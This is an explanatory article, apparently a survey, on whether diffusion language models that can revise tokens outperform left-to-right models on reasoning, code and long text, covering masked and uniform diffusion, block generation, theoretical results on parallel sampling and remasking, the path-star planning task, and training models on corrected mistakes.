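# Revising text in both directions or writing it left to right: the evidence on reasoning, code and long text

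## Generating text with and without the ability to revise

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to generate new text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time from left to right and never change a token once it is in place. A smaller family of models starts with a blank or scrambled version of a whole passage and turns it into finished text over several rounds. Most of the recent ones are diffusion language models, which engineers train to restore deliberately damaged text. Some of them can replace words they have already written. Their developers argue that this should help with mathematics, code and long documents, where an early word often depends on something that comes later.

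### Left to right

Left-to-right generation rests on the chain rule of probability. For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The network estimates one factor at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the program draws one, and that token joins the text on which the next estimate depends.

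The formula can represent any probability distribution over texts exactly. The practical difficulty is that the first factor has to be right before any of the later text exists, and for some texts that means doing all the work before writing the first word.

Suppose a user mentions a basket with four red apples and three green ones, and asks for the total followed by the breakdown. If we ignore punctuation and count each word as one token, the right answer is "Seven apples four red three green". A left-to-right model might give "Seven" a probability of 0.6 and "Eight" 0.3, and then happen to sample "Eight". The probabilities of all later words now depend on "Eight". The model may continue with "four red three green" and contradict itself, or it may write "four red four green", which matches the wrong total but also miscounts the green apples. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) call such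 mistakes "permanent" in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* and add that they spread through the rest of the output. The model can append a correction later, and many models do, but it can't remove the wrong word.

### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion damages text by blanking it out. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the procedure for LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). For each training text x, the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a blank, called the mask, with probability t. Call the damaged text z. The network receives z and predicts all the missing tokens at once, and training lowers the loss

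L = −E[ (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | z) ]

where the sum runs over the blanked positions only and E is the average over texts, rates and maskings. Dividing by t compensates for the fact that a heavily masked text has more blanks to add up. BERT, an older model for analysing text, also learned by filling blanks, but at a fixed masking rate. Varying the rate all the way up to 1 is what lets the network start from nothing and write.

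To generate text, the program lays out a row of blanks and has the network make a prediction at each one. It keeps some predictions, blanks the others again, and repeats. When the masking rate drops from t to s, the program blanks a share s/t of the new predictions. In theory it should choose these at random, but Nie and colleagues keep the predictions to which the network gives the highest probability.

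With six blanks and three rounds, two words settle in each round. Here are two invented runs for the apples:

| Round | A lucky run | An unlucky run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ □ □ red □ green | Eight apples □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | □ □ four red three green | Eight apples □ red □ green |
| 3 | Seven apples four red three green | Eight apples four red three green |

In the lucky run, the network fills in the total last, when both numbers it depends on are already there. In the unlucky run, the network was confident in "Eight" too early and can't change it afterwards, just as a left-to-right model couldn't. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes a filled blank as "locked in". This happens because masked diffusion damages text only by replacing words with blanks, so the network learns only to reverse this damage by filling blanks. As Kuleshov and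 colleagues point out, its training includes no examples of replacing a word with a better one.

LLaDA keeps a prediction once it has accepted it. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training masked models, observes that LLaDA's rule scores only the positions that were blank when the round began. Nie and colleagues call the step of blanking the less confident of these predictions "remasking", although it doesn't revise accepted words. Remasking in the stronger sense, where an accepted word can become a blank again, requires changing the sampler, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into text.

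### Uniform diffusion

During training, uniform diffusion keeps each token with probability 1 − t and otherwise replaces it with one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Because nothing marks the replacements, the network has to predict the original token at every position, including those where the token is already correct. The loss in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is therefore a sum over all positions: L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | z). This trains the network to detect wrong words and replace them.

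Generation begins with random tokens. At each step, the network computes new probabilities for every position, and the sampler keeps the reliable tokens and replaces the others with random ones. In the apple example, the text might go from "lamp of four Tuesday and blue" to "Eight apples four lamp three green", then to "Eight apples four red three green", and finally to "Seven apples four red three green". Plain masked diffusion cannot make the last change, from "Eight" to "Seven". The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a two-word example of the same process, in which "blue moon" becomes "dark cloud" and then "red sunset".

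According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models typically train faster and predict unseen text better than models with this freedom, which is one reason most open diffusion models use masks.

Both kinds of diffusion share a weakness. When the program settles several tokens in one step, it draws each independently of the others. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell", which mixes "she sells" with "they sell". A left-to-right model can avoid this mismatch because it chooses the verb after "she" is already written. Some of what revision repairs in a diffusion model is therefore damage from writing in parallel, so an improvement from adding revision is not by itself evidence that the model has gained anything over left-to-right writing.

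### Writing in blocks

The procedures above need a fixed length, but answers vary in length. The usual solution is to generate a block of tokens by diffusion, freeze it, and start the next block to its right. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 32 tokens for LLaDA, 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and 256 for DiffusionGemma. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma, an open model, by retraining its left-to-right model Gemma 4. Freezing also saves computation, because the program can store what the network computed for finished blocks and reuse it.

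A block model therefore generates blocks from left to right and uses diffusion within each one. With blocks of three words, it would freeze "Eight apples four" before generating "three green", and even uniform diffusion could not correct the total. DiffusionGemma generates a 1,000-token answer in four blocks and cannot correct an error in the first once it begins the second. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes tokens from earlier blocks as "permanently frozen". This hardly matters for a short calculation, but it matters a good deal for a long proof or a program whose first function turns out to need another argument.

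### Three properties that often travel together

Accounts of diffusion models tend to present their flexibility as a single thing. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, for example, has one item for "Bidirectional context & self-correction". It pays to take the bundle apart:

- **Bidirectional context** is access to the tokens on both sides of the position being predicted.
- **Free order** means filling positions in whatever order the model or sampler chooses.
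- **Revision** means changing a token after it has been written.

| Way of generating | Bidirectional context | Free order | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | no | no | no |
| Plain masked diffusion | yes | yes | no |
| Masked diffusion that can reopen settled tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform diffusion | yes | yes | yes |
| Masked or uniform diffusion in blocks | right-hand side only to the end of the block | within the block | within the block, if the method allows it at all |

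Plain masked diffusion uses bidirectional context and can fill in words in any order, but it cannot revise a word it has written. The lucky run above reached the right total without changing any words, because the model wrote "Seven" last, when "four" and "three" were already in place to its right. If a plain masked model beats a left-to-right model on a puzzle, the advantage may come from bidirectional context, free order or training data, but not from revision.

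Even a careful survey can confuse postponing decisions with revising them. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists "iterative refinement" among the advantages of these models, and explains it as accepting confident tokens early while uncertain regions stay masked. This may well be a good policy, but it doesn't change any token that has already been accepted.

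Bidirectional context is also less useful than it sounds. In the first round of masked diffusion, the model has only the user's request and blanks to work from. Text to the right of a blank becomes available only as the model fills it in, and by then a plain masked model can no longer change part of its answer.

### From translation to general models

The first of these systems came from machine translation, and they could revise. Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Mask-Predict*, trained a network to fill blanks in a translation using the words on both sides. Their program writes a complete draft in one step, then repeatedly blanks the words with the lowest confidence and predicts them again. Unlike LLaDA's rule, this one can reopen a word that has survived an earlier round. They trace a German sentence through three drafts of twelve tokens:

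1. "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November."
2. "The departure of French combat troops was completed on 20 November."
3. "The withdrawal of French combat troops was completed on November 20th."

The program blanked eight tokens after the first draft and four after the second. Two of those four had been unchanged since the first draft. The doubled "completed" is the same kind of error as "she sell", and one round of revision removed it. Revision also improved a word that was already passable, changing "departure" to "withdrawal".

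In the same year, Gu, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Levenshtein Transformer*, introduced a model that generates text by editing it. In each round, the model deletes unwanted tokens, inserts placeholders where something is missing, and fills them. The text can therefore grow or shrink, which is not possible when a model only replaces tokens in a fixed number of positions. Gu and colleagues wanted the model to edit as people do, who can "revise, replace, revoke or delete any part of their generated text". They trained the deletion and insertion parts on each other's output.

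Savinov, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Step-unrolled Denoising Autoencoders for Text Generation*, presented SUNDAE, which starts from random tokens and repeatedly improves the whole text. It is a close ancestor of today's uniform diffusion. They trained the network to repair both scrambled text and its own attempted repairs, because in use it has to improve its own unfinished text. They also argued that writing left to right rules out going back over a complete draft to make it more consistent, as human writers do all the time.

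In translation, the main advantage of these systems over left-to-right models was speed. Their quality came close but was not clearly better. Mask-Predict and SUNDAE each scored about one point lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The Levenshtein Transformer matched or slightly beat left-to-right models on some language pairs, though its best scores came from training on the output of a left-to-right model.

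As text diffusion models grew larger, built-in revision disappeared for a while. Kuleshov and colleagues report that diffusion models that work directly on tokens began to match left-to-right models at small scale in 2024. LLaDA, released in February 2025, was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, retrained Qwen2.5, an existing left-to-right model, for masked diffusion on 580 billion tokens. Dream can generate text in any order and fill gaps in a given text. LLaDA and Dream are both masked models, and in their basic form neither changes a word once it has been filled in. Also in 2025, Inception's Mercury became the first commercial diffusion language model, and Google previewed Gemini Diffusion in May. DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026 (Willison, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*), brought uniform diffusion, and therefore built-in revision, to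 a large open model.

### Two measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 0.3 and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems. Pass@1 depends on how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k for large k also depends on how varied its answers are, so two models can rank differently on the two measures.

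Tokens per forward pass is the average number of tokens a model produces each time the network runs. An ordinary left-to-right model scores 1. Suppose DiffusionGemma writes 512 tokens as two blocks, with 12 refinement steps for each block and one extra run in between to store the first. It then produces 512 / (12 + 12 + 1), or about 20 tokens per pass, which is also the average in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. The measure bears on quality because a model with a high figure settles more tokens in each step and has fewer steps in which to revise them.

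### The claim

Google DeepMind claims on its *Gemini Diffusion* page that diffusion models can "error correct during the generation process" and that this helps them excel at editing, "including in the context of math and code". It also claims that the model produces more coherent text because it generates whole blocks at once.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* argues that reasoning and planning often involve cases where "early decisions depend on eventual outcomes". With bidirectional context, later tokens can shape earlier ones, and repeated refinement lets a model revise a premature choice. The report supports this with a worked example, in which Google DeepMind's team asked two models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then worked through the steps, reached −25 and appended a correction. DiffusionGemma also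 initially favoured −1, but it moved to −15 at the next step and settled on the correct answer, −25, after five steps in total.

The example shows how revision can help, but its setup favours revision about as much as any could. The prompt required the answer before the reasoning, and the team had switched off the mode in which both models reason before they reply. Gemma 4 found −25 as soon as it had room to calculate. The example therefore doesn't show whether revision still helps when the left-to-right model can reason first, which is how people now use such models for hard problems.

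The strong claim is that models able to revise using the text on both sides will reason more accurately, write better code and produce more coherent long text than left-to-right models. The weaker claim is that they will match left-to-right models, and "match" can mean at least three things.

**Equal accuracy regardless of computation** compares only the models' final scores, however many steps or tokens they used. This standard is the easiest to check and the least informative, because either kind of model can usually become more accurate by using more computation.

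Tokens per forward pass is a poor measure of how much computation a model uses. DiffusionGemma needs few passes, but each one covers 256 positions. With 12 steps, it processes every position about 12 times, while a left-to-right model that stores earlier results processes each position once. The diffusion model still finishes sooner because it uses hardware that would otherwise be idle. With the same amount of computation, a left-to-right model could write a much longer chain of reasoning or sample several answers, and a fair comparison should probably allow this.

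Researchers also disagree about how much computation masked diffusion models need for training. Nie and colleagues compared LLaDA with left-to-right models they trained using the same amount of computation, and found that the models performed about equally well across six tasks. They discuss an earlier estimate that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as left-to-right training to reach the same likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. They reply that likelihood only indirectly indicates task performance, and that diffusion training optimises a bound on likelihood rather than likelihood itself. Kuleshov and colleagues add that later work has made training more efficient.

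**Equal accuracy after equal training** is the standard that bears most directly on revision, and the well-known models do not meet it. It requires the same data, the same starting point and the same amount of tuning, so that only the way of generating text differs. Dream was trained on 580 billion tokens, but it started from Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion, so its abilities are partly inherited. DiffusionGemma scores below the Gemma 4 model it came from, but its developers had used less than a tenth of the original training budget, tuned it for speed, and kept design choices made for left-to-right writing. Dream's good scores and DiffusionGemma's lower ones are therefore both weak evidence about whether revision helps.

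Sampler settings can make even a well-matched comparison misleading. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, warns that diffusion samplers make it easy to trade variety for apparent quality. One model can then look much better than another only because its sampler was set to give up more variety.

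## What has been proved about revision and generation order

The chain rule expresses any probability distribution over texts as a product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, so left-to-right writing can in principle produce any distribution that revision can. Theorists can still ask how much computation and memory each method needs, and whether training will find the right probabilities.

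A popular argument against left-to-right models is that their errors accumulate. If a model picks a wrong token with probability ε at each position and can't undo it, a text of L tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)^L. With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, that is about 13%. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) set out this argument and its limits in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A model that picks the right token 99% of the time has already learned nearly everything it needs, and a separate program that checks the text and backtracks might correct many of its errors. The formula also assumes that only one answer is right, which is rarely true of an essay or a program.

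Most theorems about revision and generation order concern what a model could do if its predictions were ideal or nearly so, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's main result concerns what a model actually learns when trained on a path-finding task.

### Drawing two words at once

Suppose a text is always either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 1/2, and a masked model starts with two blanks. The network correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 1/2 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 1/2 each in the second. The program then draws the two words independently, so the four combinations are equally likely, and half the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York".

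Better training would not help, because the mistake lies in the drawing. Its size is the conditional total correlation, which *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) defines as

TC(X_B | X_A) = Σ H(Xᵢ | X_A) − H(X_B | X_A)

Here A is the set of positions already filled, B is the set that the program fills in this round, and the sum runs over the positions in B. H is entropy, the average amount of information in bits. Each city word carries 1 bit, and the pair also carries 1 bit because either word determines the other. Drawing both at once therefore introduces an error of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For a masked model with perfect predictions, the sum of these errors over all rounds is exactly the divergence between the true distribution and that of the finished texts. *The Lattice of Transition Laws* (2026) credits this identity to earlier work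 on parallel generation.

Filling in one word in one round and the other in the next reduces the error to zero. *ParallelBench* (2025) proves more generally that splitting one round's tokens over two rounds cannot raise the bound on this error.

Revision offers another way out, but it depends on which words the program changes together. Starting from "New Angeles":

| What the program does | Result |
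|---|---|
| Predicts the second word again from the first | "New York", every time |
| Predicts the first word again from the second | "Los Angeles", every time |
| Replaces both at once, predicting each from the other's old value | "Los York", then "New Angeles", then "Los York", without end |
| Blanks both and draws again | A mismatch half the time |

Changing only one word always repairs a mismatched pair, and the two cities still come out equally often. Changing both at once fails because each new word matches a word that is replaced in the same step. Tossing a coin for each word to decide whether to change it would break the cycle. Exactly one word would then change with probability 1/2, which repairs the pair, so each round halves the share of mismatches. The share falls from 1/2 after the first draw to 1/64 after five rounds of revision.

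A model that can revise therefore also needs a good schedule for revising. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* acknowledges this problem, and the model's sampler reduces the harm by accepting only tokens with low uncertainty. Timing may matter in other large models too. In *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), a model scored 91.1% on school mathematics problems when it blanked doubtful tokens and refilled them later, and 89.4% when it replaced them immediately. The experiment could not establish how much of this difference came from the delay.

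### How many rounds a correct text needs

How much this error matters depends on the measure of quality. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied plain masked diffusion under two measures in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*. Perplexity, which reflects fluency, is roughly how surprising the average token is. The sequence error rate is the probability that an output breaks the rules of the language at least once.

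Feng and colleagues studied n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. They proved that a well-trained masked model needs on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ rounds to come within a margin ε of the best possible perplexity, however long the text is. Getting whole sequences right can take more rounds as the text gets longer. They constructed a language of 16 symbols, driven by a hidden state that changes from one position to the next, and proved that for some constant C, a masked model using C × L rounds on a text of length L gets more than half its sequences wrong. To get at least half of them right, the number of rounds therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length.

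A list of city names shows why both results are plausible. Suppose a program writes 100 names, each "New York" or "Los Angeles", and assigns every word at random to one of N rounds. The two words of a name fall in the same round with probability 1/N, and when they do, they mismatch half the time, so a name is wrong with probability 1/(2N). With 50 rounds, 1% of names are wrong and the whole list is right about 37% of the time. With 1,000 names and the same 50 rounds, 1% are still wrong, but the chance of a perfect list drops to about 1 in 23,000. Raising that chance back to 37% takes 500 rounds.

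Feng and colleagues also trained masked and left-to-right models of the same size on a million sequences from each of several artificial languages. The masked models matched the left-to-right models' perplexity after about 64 rounds. But even after 2,048 rounds, four times the maximum sequence length, they still generated some sequences with errors, while the left-to-right models made none. With that many rounds, few neighbouring tokens are drawn in the same round, so some of the remaining gap may come from imperfect predictions rather than from drawing tokens in parallel.

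The bad result depends on filling positions in random order. For the city list, two rounds would be enough if the program filled every first word and then every second word. Choosing positions by confidence, as LLaDA does, may not find this schedule. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) proves that if a program fills only tokens whose confidence passes a threshold, the number of rounds it needs grows with the total information in the text. The 100 first words are independent coin tosses, so the network's confidence in each one stays low. A program with a strict threshold would fill them a few at a time, although it could safely draw them all at once. *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) therefore analyses the best possible rule for choosing each batch based on all the tokens filled so far.

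These results don't cover models that revise. In *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave the first proof that uniform diffusion can need fewer rounds. They traced this advantage to something other than the commonly expected reason, which is that uniform diffusion can correct clashes afterwards.

The sampler must draw a string from a secret list of 2^k random strings, each d bits long, without knowing k. It can query the network at any level of noise. The network's predictions are accurate on average, but an adversary decides where their small errors fall. Suppose a query shows m of the d bits and masks the rest. If m is well below k, so many strings on the list match the visible bits that the masked bits look like coin tosses. If m is well above k, visible bits guessed without knowing the list almost certainly match no string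 on it, so the adversary can let the network answer with anything. The network's answer has to reveal something useful only when m is close to k.

This informative window covers about log(d)/d of the noise levels for masked diffusion and about √(log(d)/d) for uniform diffusion, where it is far wider and easier to find. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a masked sampler may need about d queries where a uniform one needs √d. For strings of d = 10,000 bits, that is 10,000 queries against 100. Gaussian diffusion, which adds continuous noise to a numerical version of the text, has the same advantage over masked diffusion.

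The theorem shows that the type of noise can matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence that correcting mistakes helps. Chen and Wang stress that the gap does not arise because masked models commit to their tokens. The theorem also concerns random strings with errors placed by an adversary, which are very different from English.

### Order and parallel work

The effect of letting a model generate text in any order is easier to separate from revision, and in theory it is surprisingly small. In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that a model writing strictly from left to right can reproduce the output of a masked model that fills one position per step, in any order. The left-to-right model does this by writing both a position and a token at each step. When the masked model would fill the fifth blank with "green", the left-to-right model writes "position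 5, green" as the next item in its list. It can then use attention, the mechanism by which these networks look up other tokens, to put the tokens in the right order.

To isolate generation order, Yang and colleagues gave the left-to-right model the same bidirectional network and padded its text with blanks. This model also needs a few extra layers and a final step to rearrange the answer. The theorem is therefore about order alone and doesn't cover the ordinary left-to-right models in use. It also doesn't show whether one order is easier to learn.

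A clearer advantage of parallel writing is that it can need far fewer rounds. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) give the example of an arithmetic expression that takes eleven steps one operation at a time, but three when the model works out independent parts together. They prove that masked models can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the length. The model merges neighbouring results in pairs, so 1,024 symbols take about 10 rounds. Left-to-right reasoning cannot recognise every regular language in logarithmically many steps, provided a standard assumption about the limits of shallow circuits holds.

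A left-to-right model can catch up by taking more steps. Svete and Sabharwal show that each kind of model can imitate the other if it uses extra space or steps. Working in parallel also loses its advantage on some problems, including linear programming in general, unless a widely held conjecture is false. These problems seem to need to be solved one step at a time, and an ordinary left-to-right model does this with less computation.

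They also point out a problem with the usual theory of masked diffusion. Suppose the program fills positions in random order and the network predicts every blank perfectly. In some runs the program will fill in the final answer first, so the network must be able to produce it from the question alone, in a single pass. Such a model can solve only problems that need no intermediate steps. A masked model that reasons has to choose which positions to fill first, and it may be unable to predict the others until those are filled.

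Svete and Sabharwal let their ideal model change tokens it has already written. They prove that a model that cannot do this can solve the same problems if it has more room for output, so revision saves space in their setting.

### Memory that can be reused

The strongest theoretical case for revision concerns space. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, describe a computation as a circuit made of layers of simple logical operations, where each layer works on the results of the one before. The number of layers is the depth d, and the size of the largest layer is the width w. A plain masked model can compute one layer per round, but it must keep every intermediate result, so its text needs as many positions as the circuit has operations.

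To compute a circuit with d layers of width w, a model with remasking needs only two work areas. It writes the next layer in one, blanks the other, and swaps their roles. With a counter for the current layer, it needs 2w + 2⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ positions in total. A model that can replace tokens directly writes the new layer over the old one and needs w + ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉. For a circuit of 1,000 layers with 100 operations each, the plain model needs 100,000 positions, the remasking model 220 and the replacing model 110. All three take about 1,000 rounds. A left-to-right model can do the same computation in about 100,000 steps.

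Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model of computation, a set of processors that share a memory. A plain masked model with room for S tokens can't solve problems that take an ordinary computer much more than S³ steps, because it uses up its positions as it works. Left-to-right models have the same limit. With remasking, the model needs only enough room for what the computation has to store at any one time.

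Remasking changes which problems a model can solve when the length of the text may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Under that limit, plain masked and left-to-right models can solve problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Masked models with remasking can solve everything in PSPACE, the problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

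A puzzle with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations. To try them all, a model that can erase reuses the same few positions, while a model that records every attempt needs at least 20 million tokens. Both still make a million attempts, so the theorem removes a limit on memory but doesn't reduce the time. With 60 choices there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and erasing doesn't reduce that number.

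Current systems also make far fewer revisions than the theorem allows. DiffusionGemma takes at most 48 refinement steps on each block. Erasing is also not the only way to free up memory. Yang and colleagues note that a left-to-right model could imitate an editing model by writing extra steps, such as regular summaries of the current state to continue from, though they consider this too contrived to be good training material. Left-to-right transformers can carry out any computation if they can write enough intermediate steps, and *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends this line of work to far simpler predictors.

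Jiang and colleagues also prove a strict gap when the text has no spare room at all. The task is to draw a random string of n bits with an even number of 1s. A model with revision does it in two rounds:

1. It fills the first n − 1 positions with random bits and the last with 0, for example 1 1 0 0.
2. It keeps the first bit and replaces each of the others with 1 if it differed from its left-hand neighbour, and with 0 if it did not. The example becomes 1 0 1 0.

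The number of 1s after the first bit now equals the number of times the original string switched between 0 and 1. That number is even if the original string starts and ends with 0, and odd if it starts with 1 and ends with 0, in which case the first bit makes the total number of 1s even. Every string with an even number of 1s is equally likely, and each replacement depends on only two bits.

Without revision, no fixed number of rounds is enough for strings of every length. Any bits the model writes first must be completely random, and it can't change them, so the remaining blanks have to make the number of 1s even. If very few blanks remained, the model would in effect be working out whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s. A classic theorem rules this out for the kind of shallow circuit that Jiang and colleagues use to represent the network. Each round must therefore leave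 at least the square root of the number of blanks it started with, so after any fixed number of rounds, a long enough string still has blanks.

Either of two changes to the assumptions would close the gap. If the text had n extra positions, a plain masked model could write the random string in them in the first round and the answer in the second. If the network could count, as in some mathematical models of transformers, it could write n − 1 random bits and then compute the last one. Jiang and colleagues argue that shallow circuits without counting fairly represent transformers with limited numerical precision, but the result depends heavily on that assumption.

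The resources revision requires also depend on how they are counted. Jiang and colleagues let a model change any number of tokens in a round and count only the rounds, whereas *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) counts the revisions over the whole run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer rounds does not necessarily mean less computation or a shorter wait.

### Inserting and deleting

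Like the Levenshtein Transformer, Yang and colleagues' proposed editing model can change the length of a text, by inserting blanks anywhere and deleting unneeded ones. Their test case is a language of matched brackets with at least two kinds of bracket. A model with insertion can start with a valid string and add matching pairs inside it. The string stays valid at every step, and the model can produce any valid string this way. They prove that for any given left-to-right model, there is a length beyond which it cannot guarantee every valid string some chance of appearing.

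The proof relies on producing such strings being as hard as checking them, and a transformer of fixed depth can't check them at every length in a single pass. The result concerns the full range of long strings, so a model could fail this test and still write correct brackets in every program it is used to write. The proof also depends on the network doing little computation between one token and the next, so it presumably applies less strongly to a model that can do some working first.

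Yang and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, some editing processes are too complex for any left-to-right model of fixed depth to imitate if it records each edit only as a short instruction giving the operation, the position and the new token. The model has to reconstruct the current text from all the edits so far. Adding more information to the record, such as an occasional full copy of the text, would avoid this problem but make the record longer.

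### What training finds

A theorem about what a model could compute assumes that its parameters are set correctly. Svete and Sabharwal leave open whether training can find the parameters their constructions need, and suspect that some of the position arithmetic is hard for transformers to learn. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls it "a central challenge" to connect such worst-case results with the behaviour of trained models.

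Bachmann and Nagarajan study a task that is easy to solve but that ordinary training fails to teach. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections in a graph, followed by a start and a goal, and has to write the path from one to the other. Several separate paths lead out from the start, like the arms of a star. For example, if the connections are 7→12, 12→40, 7→3 and 3→25, the start is 7 and the goal is 25, then the answer is 7, 3, 25.

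The only hard step is the first, where the model must choose whether to go from 7 to 12 or to 3. The right choice depends on where each path ends. Working backwards requires no choice, because only one connection leads into 25 and only one leads into 3.

The usual training method, teacher forcing, gives the network the correct beginning of the answer and trains it to predict the next token. To predict 25 after "7, 3", the network only needs to find the connection that starts at 3. It can fit every node after the first step this way without planning a route. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

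Once the network has learned the cheat, it needs to find the whole route only to predict the first step, and the training signal for that is a single token. If the route takes l operations and the network has c candidates for each, then in the idealised account training has to search through c^l combinations, and getting all but one of the operations right gets no credit. With 10 candidates and 5 operations, that is 100,000 combinations. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a related result, that after the cheat, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, a task gradient training is known to struggle with.

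Each model was trained on up to 200,000 graphs and then tested on new graphs of the same shape. The models included small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They learned their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, the rate expected from guessing the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

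Training models to write the path backwards, from goal to start, improved performance sharply. These models still wrote one token after another and never revised. Another remedy was to hide the correct beginning of the answer during training, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the graph. That worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models could not fit the training data.

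Later work has found remedies that keep the original direction. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also trains the model to predict the order in which later tokens will appear. On graphs with five arms and paths of length five, a model trained this way reached perfect accuracy, while models trained to predict several tokens ahead failed. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead inserts a later part of the path into the training text as a subgoal.

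The path-star task is therefore good evidence that ordinary next-token training can miss an easy solution, but much weaker evidence that revision helps. A masked model could in principle solve it by filling in the node before the goal and working back to the start, without changing any token it had already filled in. A left-to-right model could do the same if it could write out the reversed path before answering. Bachmann and Nagarajan deliberately left out that intermediate step, and they see no conflict between their result and earlier proofs that training on written intermediate steps makes some otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable.

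## How left-to-right models correct their own mistakes

A left-to-right model can't erase a wrong word, but it can write a correction after it, start a second draft or, for code, write a patch that changes particular lines. The model can use its whole first draft when it does this, because the draft lies to the left of the new text. In the apple example, a model that has written "Eight apples four red three green" can add "Correction: seven apples". It can use both numbers at that point, just as a diffusion model can when it changes "Eight" to "Seven" in place.

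Writing a second draft gives a left-to-right model much of the benefit that a diffusion model gets from bidirectional context. However, the left-to-right model still has to detect the mistake and correct it.

### The −25 example

The arithmetic problem in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* shows both kinds of correction at work on the same mistake:

7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² = 7 × (11 − 3) − 81 = 56 − 81 = −25

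Both models had to answer before writing these steps, and both guessed −1. Gemma 4 added −25 after its working, while DiffusionGemma changed its guess before outputting anything.

As a result, Gemma 4's reply contains two answers and DiffusionGemma's contains one. The difference matters if a program reads only the first number, but it doesn't show that either model is better at arithmetic.

Gemma 4 did worse on Google DeepMind's second example, in which a frog tries to cross a 25-foot pond in hops of exactly 5 feet, but a lily pad at 20 feet sends it back to the 5-foot mark. Gemma 4 began with "Yes, it is possible", worked out that the frog must land on the 20-foot pad, and concluded that the crossing is impossible, but never withdrew the "Yes". DiffusionGemma also leaned towards "Yes" at first, but changed it to "No" within six steps.

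The team chose both examples to illustrate an advantage of diffusion and ran them with the models' reasoning mode, called "thinking", turned off. Two examples chosen this way can't show how often either kind of correction works.

### Training on mistakes

People who notice an error while writing usually delete it, so ordinary text contains few examples of a mistake followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving mistakes in the training text in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems, with solutions that calculate one quantity per sentence. The most common mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the numbers it depends on.

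The models often had the information they needed to notice. Just after a model named a wrong quantity, a simple classifier reading the network's internal state could recognise the mistake about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues tried two ways of using this ability:

- **Erasing.** When the classifier flagged a sentence, the program deleted it and had the model write it again, with up to ten retries per solution. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%.
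- **Retry training.** They inserted wrong starts into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. On the same problems, accuracy rose to 95%. The training used the same number of tokens as before, so the model saw fewer problems.

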